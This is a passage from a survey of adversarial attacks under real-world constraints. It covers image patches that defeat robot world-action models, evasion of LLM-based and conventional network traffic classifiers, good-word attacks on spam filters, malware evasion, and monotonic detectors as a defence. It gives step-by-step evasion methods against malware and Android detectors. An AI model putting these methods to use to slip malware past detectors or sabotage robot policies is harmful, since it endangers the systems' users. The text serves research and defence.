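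The patch is an 81-by-81-pixel square in the upper-left corner of the external camera's image. It covers about 13% of that image and 6.5% of the model's whole input, which also includes a view from the robot's wrist. Without a patch, a model called FastWAM succeeded in 97.65% of 2,000 trials on 40 simulated tasks. A patch of random pixels reduced the success rate to 81.45%, and the optimised patch reduced it to zero. The optimised patch, unchanged, also reduced the success rates of two configurations of another model, DreamWAM, to 1.45% and 1.00%.

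The linear example does not explain how a corner of the image can have this much influence, because the writable features in a linear model cannot alter the effect of the fixed ones. In this encoder they can, so the attacker can change what the encoder passes on about the rest of the scene without touching a pixel outside the square. Lu and colleagues traced this to the attention layer, which mixes information from different parts of the image. They measured the share of the change in the encoder's features that lay outside the area corresponding to the patch. It was less than 1% before the attention layer, 71% after it and 79% in the final output. With a random patch, it stayed at around 1% throughout. When they restored parts of the attention computation to their values on the clean image, most of the change outside the patch disappeared.

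#### Size, position and knowledge

Patches tend to become effective over a fairly narrow range of sizes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) and *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also tested patches of different sizes, both against vision-language-action models. The attacker has full access to the target in the first paper and designs the patch on a surrogate model in the second.

| Paper | What the attacker can inspect | Patch size, as share of the image input | Result |
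|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | The target model | 2% | Attack succeeds 77% of the time |
| | | 5% | Attack succeeds 99% of the time |
| Lu and colleagues | The target's visual encoder | 3.35% | Robot succeeds 65.60% of the time |
| | | 3.96% | Robot succeeds 3.85% of the time |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | A surrogate model | 3% | Robot succeeds 79.75% of the time |
| | | 5% | Robot succeeds 61.50% of the time |
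| | | 10% | Robot succeeds 20.75% of the time |

The attackers with more knowledge needed smaller patches, but the papers attack different models, so knowledge may not be the only reason. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the robot's success rate dropped when the patch size increased from 3.35% to 3.96%. Random patches of the same two sizes left the robot succeeding about 90% of the time, so the drop is not simply due to the larger patch hiding more of the scene.

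Knowing which encoder the target uses seems to matter a lot. Lu and colleagues also used the attack from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to design a patch against a vision-language-action model, with the same size as their own patch, and tested it on FastWAM. The robot still succeeded 76.55% of the time, not much less than with a random patch.

The patch's position also matters. Lu and colleagues could reduce FastWAM's success to zero from any corner of the external view by optimising a new patch for that corner. When they moved the upper-left patch to another corner without optimising it again, the robot succeeded at least 93.5% of the time, about as often as with random pixels there. Their attacker therefore needs control of a particular set of pixels in every frame. Someone who can tamper with the camera feed has this control, but someone who leaves a printed patch on a table may not, because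 the camera sees the patch at an angle and the robot's arm may cover part of it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, simulated these physical effects by placing a square patch 25 cm wide under the object that the robot had to move, drawing it in the correct perspective for both cameras, and hiding the parts behind other objects. In this setting, TAPDreamer reduced FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 41.5%, compared with 62.25% for a random patch. With TAPDreamer, the success rate of another model, LaWAM, was 88.5%, only slightly below the 92.25% for a random patch.

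The tests also differ in where the patch is and how much of the image it covers, so the physical effects may not account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues were also comparing TAPDreamer with their own method. Still, their patch, which they designed for these conditions with full access to FastWAM, left FastWAM succeeding 32.5% of the time. LaWAM, which they had not used in designing the patch, succeeded about 37% of the time against it. These success rates are seriously low for a robot, but they are far above the zero that Lu and colleagues reached by replacing pixels directly.

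Some evidence comes from real robots. Lu and colleagues report that FastWAM's success at putting a banana in a bowl fell from 92% to 0% over 50 trials, and that DreamWAM's fell from 80% to 20% with the same patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch 18 cm wide reduced a robot arm's success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The patch stood on a rigid support and roughly faced the camera, which avoids much of the problem with perspective.

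### Records with fixed features

Attackers also often control only part of the input when it is a record, such as a summary of a network connection. An attacker who wants malicious traffic to look benign controls only their own end of the connection.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested how many features such an attacker needs. They used NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network connections with 41 features, in which each connection is labeled benign or as one of four types of attack. Their method changes one feature at a time. It looks for a feature that it can increase or decrease to raise the score for "benign" and lower the combined score of the other classes. It repeats this until the classifier gives the wanted answer or the method reaches its limit on the number of features changed. It does not use a norm to keep the individual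 changes small.

To measure the effect of partial control, Sheatsley and colleagues limited the attacker to random sets of writable features and ran the attack on the same 317 records each time. They tried up to 1,500 sets of each size, for a total of 17.7 million attempts. The success rate began to fall noticeably only when the attacker was limited to about 12 features. With five, it was slightly under 50%.

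This experiment measures the effect of the restriction itself, because the classifier, the records and the attack method stay the same and only the number of writable features changes. The attack is still possible with five features, as Sheatsley and colleagues emphasise, but the restriction roughly halves the attacker's successes. In the paper's main experiments, where the attacker could use all the features within the rules of the network protocols, success rates were above 95%.

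The attacker can lose so many features before it matters partly because the attack needs only a few. In one of the main experiments, it changed only about four features on average. It often changed the type of service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most of the IRC connections in the data were benign. An attacker who can change only five features may therefore do much better if the type of service is one of them, and the average of just under 50% doesn't show this difference.

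The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the classifier, which makes evasion easier. But the 317 records were the ones the classifier assigned to the correct class most confidently, which probably makes evasion harder. The classifiers were not very good to begin with. In one run, before any attack, a similar classifier labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records as benign.

#### Sorting features by who controls them

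Random sets of features show how the number matters, but they don't correspond to any particular attacker. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, starts from what the sender of the traffic can actually change, and sorts the features into groups. For NSL-KDD, the groups are:

- 20 directly controllable features, which depend only on the sender, such as the number of bytes sent.
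- 9 indirectly controllable features, which summarise many connections, such as the number of recent connections to the same service. The sender can influence these by changing their behaviour over time.
- 12 uncontrollable features, which depend on the other end of the connection, the network or the monitoring system, such as the number of bytes received.

The attacker can change the 20 directly controllable features but not the other 21. Li also scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and lets the attacker move each writable feature by at most ε, where ε ranges from 0.01 to 0.5. This combines a mask with an ℓ∞ limit, so the attacker can't compensate for the mask with the unlimited changes that make patches so effective.

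The targets are large language models (LLMs) that receive a written description of a connection and classify it. The attacker cannot query the LLMs, so they train a surrogate made of decision trees on public data and design the altered records against it. Li tested seven LLMs and two conventional classifiers on five datasets and kept the 27 combinations of LLM and dataset in which the LLM was reasonably accurate without an attack.

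Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Li's version of PGD estimates one by moving each writable feature by 0.001 and measuring how the surrogate's loss changes. Averaged over the values of ε, the resulting changes made the LLMs misclassify the following shares of the records that they had originally classified correctly:

| Dataset | Directly controllable features | LLM misclassifications |
|---|---|---|
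| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 29% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 31% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69% |

These figures include benign traffic that the LLM mistook for an attack. For malicious traffic alone, Li reports success rates between 39% and 78%. But these rates count any wrong class as a success, so they can include cases where the LLM mistook one type of attack for another and would still have raised an alarm.

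It is also unclear how much of this success comes from the attack's design. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so moving a feature by 0.001 often has no effect, and the estimated gradient is then zero. The attack starts from a random point within the limits, so some of its changes are random. In a separate test on RT-IoT2022 with one of the LLMs, the designed changes succeeded 61% of the time and random changes to the same features 45%. On NSL-KDD, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average success rate only from 27% to 29%. Some LLMs may be unreliable when the numbers in a description change slightly.

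Li acknowledges that the altered records may not correspond to real traffic. For example, the attack can produce fractional packet counts. On NSL-KDD, rounding them had no measurable effect on the success rate at the smallest ε but reduced it by 22% to 26% at ε = 0.15 and above. The method also ignores dependencies between features and does not check that the malicious traffic would still work. These omissions overstate the attacker's strength. Freezing the indirectly controllable features understates it, since a patient attacker could change some of them. Deciding which group a feature belongs to also takes judgement, and Li gives connection duration as a borderline case.

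Li's study does not include a run of the same attack with all the features writable, so it does not measure the effect of the restriction. The attack did better on RT-IoT2022, where a third of the features are writable, than on NSL-KDD, where almost half are, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate that effect.

Li's 29% on NSL-KDD is also not comparable with the just under 50% that Sheatsley and colleagues got on the same dataset with a quarter as many features. Sheatsley's attacker knew the classifier and had no ℓ∞ limit, while Li's had to work through a surrogate and keep every change within ε. Either difference could outweigh the effect of Li's 15 extra features.

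## When the attacker can add content but not remove it

The traffic sender in Li's study could raise or lower each writable feature within a limit. Many attackers can instead add as much as they like to a program file or message, but removing anything could break the program or defeat the message's purpose.

Sometimes removing content is possible but difficult. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, while removing an imported function requires the program's source code, which a criminal who rents the malware from its developer may not have. Adding content to a PDF is particularly easy because, as Biggio and colleagues explain, the format lets anyone append a new version of the document that contains extra objects and leaves the old ones in place.

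### The constraint on features

If the features are counts, or a 1 or 0 for whether something is present, adding content can raise them but not lower them. The feasible set is then

Φ(x) = { x′ : x ≤ x′ ≤ u },

where u holds the highest value each feature can take. This is the same box constraint as in the attack on PDF detectors.

An attacker who can only add content cannot lower a feature that counts occurrences, but can lower one that measures a proportion. Suppose one byte value makes up 10 of the 100 bytes in a file, and the attacker appends 100 bytes with other values. The count is still 10, but that value's share of the file falls from 10% to 5%.

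### Good-word attacks

Suppose a linear spam filter blocks messages that score above 2. The word "offer" has a weight of +2 and "prize" has a weight of +1.5, so a message with both words scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting", which has a weight of −1.2, and the score falls to 2.3. Adding "minutes", with a weight of −1.0, lowers it to 1.3, so the message passes and the recipient can still read about the offer and the prize.

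The lowest score that the spammer can reach by adding words is

w·x + (the sum of wᵢ over all absent words with negative weights).

If a message still scores above the threshold after the spammer adds every word with a negative weight, no other added words will help. Real filters give negative weights to so many words that the spammer's main problem is finding them.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would need to add. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together. The table shows how many added words they estimated would get half of the blocked spam through, with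 ranges covering four collections of English text.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Does not work | Does not work |
| Most frequent words in English texts | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in English texts but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By sending test messages to the filter | About 30 | About 30 |

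Random words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. The third method works much better and needs no access to the filter, only public collections of spam and ordinary text. A spammer using test messages first finds one that the filter only just blocks, then adds candidate words one at a time to see which ones get it through.

Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was not clearly safer because it also relied on more extreme weights. Its strongest good word alone provided 63% of the score reduction that the median blocked message needed to pass the filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek's preliminary results suggested that frequent retraining helps.

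### Adding content to malware

The PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues is a good-word attack applied to files. It most often added keywords that occur mainly in legitimate PDFs. One of these keywords corresponds to comments, so the attacker can raise its count by inserting comments. The insert-only constraint limited the attacker somewhat, because a malicious file that has to keep all its original keywords can't always be made to resemble a legitimate one.

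Attacks on Android malware detectors followed the same pattern. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack on a neural network in which the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any, and the additions could not interfere with existing features. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than 20 additions to the app's manifest file were enough to evade detection.

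Some detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2018) attacked one such detector, the neural network MalConv, by appending bytes to 200 malicious programs. When they used the network's gradient to choose the bytes, 60% of the programs evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect. The successful attacks repeatedly used a few byte values, which suggests that the network had learned to treat certain byte patterns as signs of a harmless program.

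The position of the added bytes matters because networks of this kind process only up to a fixed number of bytes. If a file already reaches that length, the network doesn't process anything appended to the end, so the attacker has to add content earlier in the file. This can be even more useful to the attacker, because content inserted near the beginning can push some of the original bytes past the limit. An attacker who can only add content can therefore remove evidence from the network's input, even though that evidence is still in the file.

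These attacks have also worked on detectors in everyday use. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a study in which Liang and colleagues inserted features associated with legitimate pages into phishing pages and got them past the classifier then built into Chrome.

Herzog and colleagues also tested current Android detectors. They let the attacker add up to 100 code fragments to each malicious app, chosen from 33,280 that earlier researchers had taken from benign apps. Against the detectors whose scores could fall when features were added, an attacker with full knowledge of the model hid an average of 96% of the malware that the detector had originally caught. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector and picked fragments at random hid 62%. Random choices worked here, unlike in the spam and MalConv experiments, probably because every fragment brought some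 of a benign app's features with it. The test was deliberately severe in allowing as many as 100 fragments, and it used precomputed effects on the features instead of building and running each altered app.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

The one-sided constraint also suggests a defence. A detector is monotonic if its score f never falls when a feature rises, so that x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). An insert-only attack cannot hide a file that such a detector already catches:

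1. The detector catches x, so f(x) > T. The attacker can only add, so x ≤ x′.
2. Therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x) > T, and the detector catches x′ too.

The proof holds no matter how much content the attacker adds or how much they know about the detector. Voting-based certificates can cover other kinds of edits, but only up to a limited size.

A linear filter is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. If the spam filter above gives "meeting" and "minutes" a weight of 0, the padded message still scores 3.5 and stays blocked. However, a monotonic detector can't treat any content as evidence that a file is harmless, because an attacker could add the same content. The filter therefore also blocks a colleague's legitimate email containing the minutes of a meeting about a prize offer, which scores 3.5 too.

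To build a monotonic detector for Windows programs, Incer and colleagues first worked out which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept features such as the files a program opens, since opening another file is easy but avoiding one may break the program. They dropped features that are easy to change either way, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They had to reverse some features. For example, a signature from a trusted company is evidence that a program is harmless, and attackers can remove such a signature but not forge one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

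About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained. Incer and colleagues trained the detector on older files and tested it on newer ones, repeating this for five dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotonic detector also had fewer features, so the monotonicity constraint may not account for the whole gap.

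The defender can avoid much of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file when either one does. In one combination, the monotonic detector caught 56% of malware by itself and the pair caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who can only add content might hide the 17% that only the other detector caught, but not the 56%.

### Non-negative networks

If a neural network's weights are all non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, the network is monotonic, meaning that increasing an input can never lower the output. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with such a network, then relaxes the restriction to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) reports that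 non-negative weights reduced evasion to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam.

According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies evaded the non-negative version of MalConv by appending bytes, although its designers had expected it to resist this attack. This may be because a network with a fixed input length pads short files to that length. Appended bytes replace the padding, which doesn't necessarily raise the input values, so the proof above doesn't automatically apply.

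Restricting the weights in only part of a network isn't enough either. Herzog and colleagues gave an Android detector called DeepDrebin non-negative weights in its last layer only. The white-box attacker still hid all the malware the detector had caught, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. Making every weight non-negative stopped the attack but made the detector much worse at distinguishing malware from harmless apps.

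Their own design, MalSets, restricts less of the network. It turns each feature of an app into a separate list of 200 numbers, then keeps only the highest value in each position across all the features. With lists of just two numbers, an app whose two features have values (3, 1) and (0, 2) gets the combined values (3, 2). If the attacker adds a feature with values (0, 5), they become (3, 5). Because MalSets takes the maximum, an added feature can raise a combined value but can't lower it. An ordinary network would add the values up, so a feature with a value of −3 in the first position could cancel the 3 that came from the malware.

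The last layer still has to be monotonic. If it subtracted the second value from the first, the added feature would lower the score from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 5 = −2. MalSets therefore uses non-negative weights in that layer, but the part that processes each feature can use negative weights.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. They report F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 100 is perfect. The table compares detectors with and without the monotonicity constraint when nobody is attacking them.

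| Type of detector | F1 without constraint | F1 with constraint | Detected malware hidden by white-box attacker, without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Maximum-based network (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so the more interesting result is that MalSets loses about a fifth of its F1 but still does slightly better than an unprotected DeepDrebin. Most of its advantage over the fully non-negative DeepDrebin probably comes from not restricting the part that processes each feature. Taking the maximum matters less, since a version of MalSets that summed non-negative values instead still reached an F1 of 36.3. It also helps that MalSets can process features that did not exist when it was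 trained, whereas the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000.

The longer list of features also eases a problem with monotonic detectors. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one plus some others, a monotonic detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all the features.

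Whether the guarantee is worth the loss in performance depends on how many attackers adapt and on how the defender retrains. In another test, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly updates. The unconstrained version of MalSets learned to detect many of them and reached an F1 of 36.7, close to the monotonic version's 38.4. The monthly updates used the apps that the detector classified with the least confidence, so the attacker then kept adding code until each app was classified as benign with high confidence and was less likely to be chosen for labelling. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3, while the monotonic version's stayed at 38.4. Without an attack, the unconstrained version scores almost ten points higher, so a defender who expects few adaptive attackers might reasonably prefer it.

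### When content can also disappear

A monotonic detector offers no protection against an attacker who can lower its feature values. In the spam example, the filter with no negative weights gives the message a score of 3.5. If the spammer misspells "offer" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score falls to 1.5 and the message passes. Microsoft likewise says that an attacker can evade monotonic malware models only by removing malicious features.

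Gimenez and colleagues tested monotonic detectors on features whose values an attacker can lower. They ran eight automated attacks, all of which left the malware working, on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had originally caught. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, an ordinary neural network still caught 82.0% of the programs under every attack, while a monotonic one caught 71.5%. Ordinary boosted decision trees caught 75.0%, and monotonic ones caught 73.5%. EMBER includes the proportions of different byte values in a file, which the attacker can lower by adding other bytes. The monotonic constraint reduced the detectors' accuracy and gave no protection.

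Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features because attackers would find them hard to lower. With these features, both monotonic detectors caught every program under every attack, but accuracy fell sharply. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. The monotonic boosted trees reached 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for unconstrained trees on the same features. A random forest, another model built from decision trees, reached 94.6% without the constraint and lost only 1.5% of its detections to the attacks. The random forest looks like the better choice on these figures, but it has no proof of robustness, and a more determined attacker might do better, since each attack had only 60 seconds per file and no access to the model's internals.

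Attackers can also replace existing content. For example, swapping a function call for an equivalent one lowers the first function's count and raises the second's. Gimenez and colleagues suggest counting the two together, because the total stays the same. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotonic network. On EMBER it reached an AUC of 93.0% and kept 96.0% of its detections. It can only learn about changes that appear in its examples, so it does not protect against new kinds of attack.

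They also prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic detector with different features. The new feature could simply be the detector's own verdict, so a detector that resists additions doesn't have to be monotonic in the original counts.

Repacking is a more serious threat to detectors that examine a file without running it. A packer hides a program's contents, often by compressing or encrypting them, and restores them when the program runs. The names of imported functions and other suspicious strings may then disappear from the file. If they do, the corresponding features fall to zero, which violates the proof's assumption that they can only rise.

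Incer and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in their feature design. They also recorded the libraries a program loaded while running in an isolated test environment, and used one feature per library, whether the program loaded it at the start or later. They replaced the separate features for individual packers with a single feature for using any packer, since an attacker could easily switch packers. But they assumed that an attacker who already used a packer would not want to stop, and that attackers would not rewrite their malware to avoid a particular library or file. These assumptions are about what attackers would find worth the effort, and someone with the source code and enough time could break them.

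*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to a log of what a program does as it runs. New lines can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so later harmless actions can't lower it. The program can only add to the log, so the constraint fits the log better than it fits a file, which the attacker can rebuild before sending. But malware can check whether it is being observed, as Gimenez and colleagues note, and hold back its malicious actions so that they never appear in the log.

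## When the altered input must remain a working program or a valid record

In several of the attacks on malware detectors in the previous section, the attacker chose new feature values without building a program that had them. These attacks take place in feature space, which consists of the numbers that a model takes as input. Problem space consists of the files, messages and network connections from which software computes those numbers. A real attacker has to deliver one of these objects.

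Software F turns an object z into a feature vector x = F(z). An attack in feature space finds a vector x′ that the model misclassifies. To use x′, the attacker needs an object z′ with F(z′) = x′. Such an object may not exist, the attacker may not know how to build it, or it may no longer do what the attacker wants.

An attacker can set each pixel of a digital image directly, so a change computed for the model's input can usually be made to the image itself. An Android malware detector might instead take as input a record of whether an app contains certain web addresses and permissions. The attacker can't convert a list of these features back into an app, and can't compute a gradient with respect to the app's code.

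### A traffic record that cannot exist

Suppose a detector reads three features of a network connection: the number of packets, their mean size and the total number of bytes. A malicious connection has 10 packets averaging 500 bytes, for a total of 5,000 bytes. The gradient shows that more packets would look less suspicious, so the attacker raises the packet count from 10 to 20 and leaves the other two features alone.

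No connection can have 20 packets averaging 500 bytes and a total of 5,000 bytes. The total must rise to 10,000, the mean must fall to 250, or both must change so that the total equals the packet count times the mean. Upper and lower bounds don't catch the error, because 20, 500 and 5,000 are all ordinary values on their own. A mask, which limits the features that can change, doesn't catch it either if the sender controls all three. Since the detector computes the features from actual traffic, the impossible record would never reach the model.

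Li's attacks on traffic classifiers ignore such dependencies. Li reports a constraint violation rate of 0%, but this shows only that the attacks did not change features outside the sender's control.

Dependencies between features can come from the way the defender computes them, as with the mean and the total, or from the application itself. For example, only a TCP connection can have TCP flags. *FENCE* (2019) presents a framework for attacking neural networks under both kinds of dependency and reports better results than several existing attacks.

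### Four constraints on real objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, argue that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should state four constraints:

- Available transformations: the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker chooses a set of tests on which the original and the altered version must agree.
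- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive whatever the defender does to the object before the model reads it, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs.

Attackers may struggle to satisfy all four constraints at once. Code that never runs can't interfere with the malware, but it is also the easiest code for a defender to delete. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for this reason. The attack added entries to the app's manifest without changing the app's behaviour, but a defender could detect and remove the unused permissions.

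They also prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if an attack in feature space can. Every object has a feature vector, so if no permitted vector fools the model, no permitted object does. This holds only if the permitted vectors include those of every object the attacker could build. A successful attack in feature space does not guarantee one on a real object, as the traffic record shows.

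### Side-effect features

Changing a real object to alter one feature often alters others. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so that an attacker who wants the features x + δ ends up with

F(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a linear detector flags apps that score above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Adding a function call with a weight of −1.2 would by itself lower the score to −0.2, but the call also adds a permission with a weight of +0.5, so the app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. A different addition with a weight of −1.1 and no side effects would lower the score to −0.1, and the app would evade detection.

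Side effects can also help the attacker, but an attacker who aims for a score just below the threshold can't rely on that. This is another reason to prefer attacks that push the score well below it.

### Building evasive Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. One target was Drebin, a linear detector whose features record the presence of components such as permissions, web addresses and function calls. The other was Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that limits the size of each weight so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both and proceeded as follows:

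1. Take the 500 features that most strongly indicate a harmless app. For each, extract pieces of code from up to five harmless apps, together with the code they depend on.
2. Insert each piece into a minimal app to see which features it brings with it, and discard pieces that would raise the score overall.
3. For each malicious app, choose the pieces that lower its score most, until the predicted score is low enough.
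4. Insert the chosen pieces and check that the detector now classifies the app as harmless.

To preserve the malware's behaviour, the attack places the new code behind conditions that are always false. A defender could delete code that obviously never runs, so Pierazzi and colleagues built the conditions from random logical formulas that are hard to analyse without running the app. They tried 100 million formulas, and none evaluated to true.

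Every app that the attack built evaded its detector. However, the software that inserted the code failed on some apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues left these out of the success rate because they regarded the failures as bugs. Counting them as failed attacks gives success rates of 90% and 85% against Drebin, depending on how far below the threshold the attacker aimed, and 80% and 73% against Sec-SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

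Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features. But one piece of code can change many features at once, and the altered apps still mostly resembled harmless ones in statistics such as size. Counting changed features therefore made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

#### Do the altered apps still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to several attacks, including their own. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a phone for four minutes, using an automated tool to operate both in the same way, and recorded calls to security-relevant functions. An altered app passed if it ran without fatal errors, never executed the injected function calls, and called every monitored function that the original called.

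| Attack | Ran without errors | Also kept the original's function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same, after one repair to the code | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same, after two repairs | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original code produced only four apps from 100 attempts against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, far from the 73% to 90% in the original paper. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to a conflict between the always-false conditions and the tool that inserted them. Changes in the underlying software since the original paper may be part of the reason for the gap. The figure of 32 is also uncertain, because the text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38.

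The test probably fails some working apps. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke even when Scano and colleagues unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and in the other two the monitoring tool couldn't record all the calls. A harmless alteration might therefore also pass on about 46 of 50 apps. Even so, between a sixth and a third of the apps from the repaired version of Pierazzi's attack probably lost some of their behaviour.

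An app that evades the detector but no longer works is useless to the attacker. On one dataset, AdvDroidZero, which can only query the detector, evaded Drebin with 84% of apps after 40 queries. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that still worked and get 48%. The same adjustment reduces DroidBreaker's rate from 94% to 86%. This assumes that broken apps are no more likely to evade the detector than working ones, which may not be true, because heavy changes could both break an app and help it evade the detector.

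The retest also showed that an attacker can greatly underestimate side effects. Pierazzi's method changed an average of 20.7 features to evade Drebin, rather than the estimated 5.0, because the insertion tool imported further code that the estimates had left out. The altered apps grew by 24% on average, compared with 0.17% for DroidBreaker, because DroidBreaker adds or disguises individual components instead of copying whole pieces of code.

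DroidBreaker accounts for side effects with a table that has a row for each feature and a column for each available change. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 otherwise. With a linear detector, multiplying each entry in a column by its feature's weight and adding the results gives the full effect of that change on the score. In the example above, the function call's column would contain +1 for the call and +1 for the permission, giving −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7. Scano and colleagues could fill in the table for Drebin by matching strings, although Pierazzi and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance.

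However, DroidBreaker's smaller changes may be easier to undo. It adds permissions that the app doesn't use and function calls in code that never runs, much like the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues criticised. It also encrypts web addresses and hides function calls, which Pierazzi and colleagues avoided because defenders may find such disguises suspicious. Scano's test thoroughly checks whether the changes preserve the app's semantics, but not whether they are plausible or robust to preprocessing.

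### Enforcing the rules during an attack

Building and running an object for every candidate change is slow, so many attacks work in feature space and try to enforce the rules there in one of several ways.

A penalty lowers the attacker's objective whenever a record breaks a rule. For the traffic record, the penalty could be |T − n × m|, which is 0 for the original and 5,000 after the attacker raises the packet count to 20. The attacker then searches for a record that maximises the model's error minus the penalty. The result may still break the rule slightly if the gain in error exceeds the penalty. For example, a record with 20 packets averaging 500 bytes and a total of 9,990 has a penalty of only 10, but it is still impossible.

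Repair recalculates the dependent features after each step. Under the rule T = n × m, it sets the total to 10,000. This removes the violation but, as with a repaired program, can have a side effect, because the new total may raise the detector's score. Repair can also make the change to a record exceed a size limit.

Projection instead replaces the altered record with the nearest valid one. If the packet count stays at 20, the valid record nearest to a mean of 500 and a total of 5,000 has a mean of about 250.6 and a total of about 5,012. This is very different from the repaired record, although both satisfy the rule. The result also depends on how the analyst scales the features, because scaling determines how much a one-byte change in the mean counts relative to a one-byte change in the total.

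All three methods require someone to write down the rules, but Sheatsley and colleagues learned theirs from data. They chose certain features, such as the protocol, as primary and recorded which other features occurred with each protocol in the training set. Their attack checks these rules whenever it selects a feature and restricts later choices accordingly, rather than projecting invalid records back onto the rules.

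These rules specify the permitted values of each feature separately for a given protocol, so they can't express T = n × m. The impossible record would pass if 20, 500 and 5,000 were each permitted for that protocol. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also be too strict, because they exclude legitimate combinations that never occur in the data. Success rates above 95% under these rules therefore don't show how many of the altered records could exist.

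An attacker who searches over real transformations doesn't need such rules. They could split the same 5,000 bytes into 20 packets, or pad the connection to 10,000 bytes, and let the detector's software compute the features. The resulting record is always valid, but the attacker still has to check that the attack works, and each attempt takes longer than changing a number.

#### Attacks on tables of data

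*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares attacks on neural networks that classify tabular data, where each row is a record such as a loan application. It uses four types of rule: some features can't change, some have upper or lower bounds, some accept only certain types of value, such as whole numbers or categories, and some depend on other features. The notation allows arithmetic between features, so a rule can require one feature to equal the product of two others (T = n × m).

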